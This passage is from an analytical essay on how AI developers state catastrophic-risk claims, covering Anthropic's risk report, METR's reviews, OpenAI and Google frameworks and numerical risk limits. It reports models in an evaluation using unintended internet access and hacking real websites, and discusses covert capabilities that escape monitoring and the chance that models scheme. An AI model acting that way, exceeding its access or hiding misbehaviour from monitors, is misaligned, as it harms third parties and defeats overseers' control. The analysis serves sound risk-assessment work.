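New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, again without defining how much risk was unreasonable.

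| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Probability and severity for each systemic risk, in numbers or words | Summary of the developer's own assessment |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers that the developer chooses | Thresholds that the developer chooses |
| Safety margin | Required, with no set size | Not required |
| Outside review | Required, with exceptions | The developer discloses whether it had any |
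| Numerical probability | Optional | Not required |

California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This probably gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague claims, because it is much easier to show that "below 0.1%" was false than that "low" was. A law that required a range of percentages would remove this advantage.

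### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July. The models include Model 2, which seems more powerful than Anthropic's best public model and which the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The part on misalignment has the structure of a calculation. Anthropic divides the risk into three types and treats each one as a product:

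risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

It then fills in the factors with words.

| Type of misalignment | Before safeguards | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe, across many situations | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
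| Unknown, severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

Readers cannot reliably calculate a combined probability from these words. For the second type, one reader might reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which gives a 2% chance of severe misalignment that the safeguards don't contain. Another might reasonably take them to mean 0.1% and 75%, which gives 0.025%, 80 times lower.

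The claims also share the assumption that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence that Anthropic's monitoring would catch. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Multiplying the factors as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk. A reviewer who puts the chance of strong covert capabilities at 5% has to add 5% of the risk she would expect if most of the other reassurances failed.

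Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice such behaviour. During one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after incidents at OpenAI. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a spot check of 10,000 runs would have had only about a 19% chance of including a case.

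The definition of misalignment also makes checking harder. Anthropic counts a model's internal computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would object to it. Full understanding may require tools that nobody has built yet. The definition is sensible for thinking about the problem, but outsiders cannot use it to count failures.

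Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims would have supported "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. That was a reasonable precaution, but these labels don't show whether the allowance was a factor of two or 100.

Some of the most useful passages in these documents report facts. Constantin (2026) writes in the news article *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Any safety case that assumed those filters covered all traffic would have been wrong for that whole period. Outsiders probably would not have discovered the gap themselves. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but now values them because Anthropic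 discloses alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model meets its "High" threshold for biological weapons if it would give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline is helpful because each new model would otherwise look harmless next to the one before it. However, the framework does not define "meaningful" or set a limit on the probability of severe harm.

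Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels so that tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. The gap serves as a safety margin, but Google does not express it as a probability. Google's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not define "severe harm", so it lacks even a defined failure whose probability could be estimated.

OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 come closer to passing than the other company claims described so far, but they had no tested upper bound, and only OpenAI could examine the conversations. The forecasts also covered fairly common failures, while the risk frameworks deal with catastrophes that nobody can count in this way.

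### A dispute over a factor of two

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to some private evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts the conclusion but not the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

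METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The top-level claim was probably true, but the safety case for it was inadequate. A reader told only that an outside reviewer agreed would not have learned that the safety case was inadequate.

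The August report led to a sharper dispute. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold that is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance. The public version of the report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

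Unlike most claims about risk, "not yet by a factor of 2" contains a number that someone could refute. But the central estimate was so close to two that the public statement may have been only slightly more likely to be true than false. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had also updated the threshold's wording since its previous report, so it had not fixed the measurement long in advance.

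METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold.

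Those findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa lists its main figures.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| Confidence interval of that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
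| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Most METR staff on the project, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models and the assumption about task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The staff's range is wider at both ends because it is a credence and has to include doubts about the method. METR gave both ranges and explained the difference, which makes its estimate easier to criticise than a single figure would be.

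Readers can't check how METR got from the benchmark scores to its overall judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up also rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

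Another METR review, on misalignment, had the opposite problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. But they used only the internal version of the risk report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but had little means of checking its facts.

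The chair of a British House of Commons committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions in the acceleration assessment. White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

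The concern about other developers is serious because publishing ways to accelerate AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But it is a much stronger reason to withhold the details from competitors than from a public body that could read them in confidence. Currently, nobody independent can dispute METR's claim the way METR could dispute Anthropic's.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wrote the piece in a personal capacity before the assessment came out. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then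 try the same methods, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge which evaluators were good.

This is a fair objection to applying the six tests to a claim like "the risk of losing control is low". Putting a number on that risk might only hide how little anyone knows. But the tests still suit the narrower claims that support it, for example that monitoring covers all internal use or that it catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour. Publishing evidence on those claims would also serve Cotra's purpose.

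### Whether to set a numerical limit on risk

Even an estimate that can be fully checked doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, while a risk threshold specifies how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability of a cyberattack costing more than a set amount.

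They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm. A risk threshold also lets a company treat different dangers consistently and compare its limits with those of other industries. Setting the threshold before testing a model makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that an awkward result is acceptable.

But capabilities are much easier to measure, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator accepts a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a model enables a billion-dollar cyberattack, and experts expect 200 amateurs a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each amateur's chance of success by no more than about one in 200,000. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could not measure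 such a small change directly. The company would have to choose a test that is much easier to run, such as a set of hacking exercises, and argue that a model that fails it stays within the limit.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested limiting existential risk to about 0.25% over an AI company's whole lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that at this level, going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views, given that people would die during a delay whom advanced AI might have saved. Greenblatt is sympathetic to a higher limit, such as 1%, and would ideally set one limit for the entire industry, since otherwise the total risk would grow with the number of companies.

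Such a limit is very strict for any one decision. If a company with a fifth of the industry took a fifth of the risk budget, it would be allowed a 0.05% risk over its lifetime. Spread evenly over 40 major models, that is about one in 80,000 for each. Suppose a reviewer would put a model's risk at one in 1,000 if its safety argument turned out to be flawed. Even if the risk were zero otherwise, the reviewer could accept at most a 1.25% chance of a flaw.

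Greenblatt doubts that companies could meet even the overall limit for AI that outperforms top human experts if they build it within a few years. One obstacle is scheming. Even with very favourable evidence about a model, Greenblatt might still see a 3% chance that it was scheming. The developer would need further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of about 12 to reach 0.25%, and the limit also has to cover other dangers.

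A strong objection to single figures such as 0.25% is that they imply more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold for this reason. Describing the risk in words leaves the same uncertainty but makes it harder to see, as the 80-fold difference between two readings of Anthropic's claims shows. A developer could instead give a range, such as 0.01% to 1%, and explain what produces it. If the risk limit falls inside that range, the developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable.

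A numerical limit may also encourage companies to bias their estimates. A company that would lose billions of dollars if its estimate were 0.3% instead of 0.2% has a strong incentive to look for an assumption that lowers it. The dispute over "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how much can depend on whether an uncertain estimate is above or below a limit. Verbal thresholds have the same weakness, and companies can rewrite them. Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The best remedy is probably for someone with no stake in the release to make the estimate, using data that the developer cannot select.

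The remaining objection is that numbers draw attention away from dangers that nobody can quantify. Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among its core threats. A total for the listed threats would look like the total risk even if it left out the worst danger. The developer can reduce this problem by stating what the figure excludes and adding a separate allowance for unlisted threats, but that allowance will be little more than a guess.

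A limit also has to change what a company does. Greenblatt expects that AI companies would probably continue even if they thought they imposed a 5% existential risk each year, because a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors. He thinks that for such companies, an open analysis of the risk is often more useful than a document meant to show that a model is safe. A limit that applied to every company would avoid the competitive problem. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the right people to set risk thresholds, but neither the EU Code nor the laws in California and New York set one.
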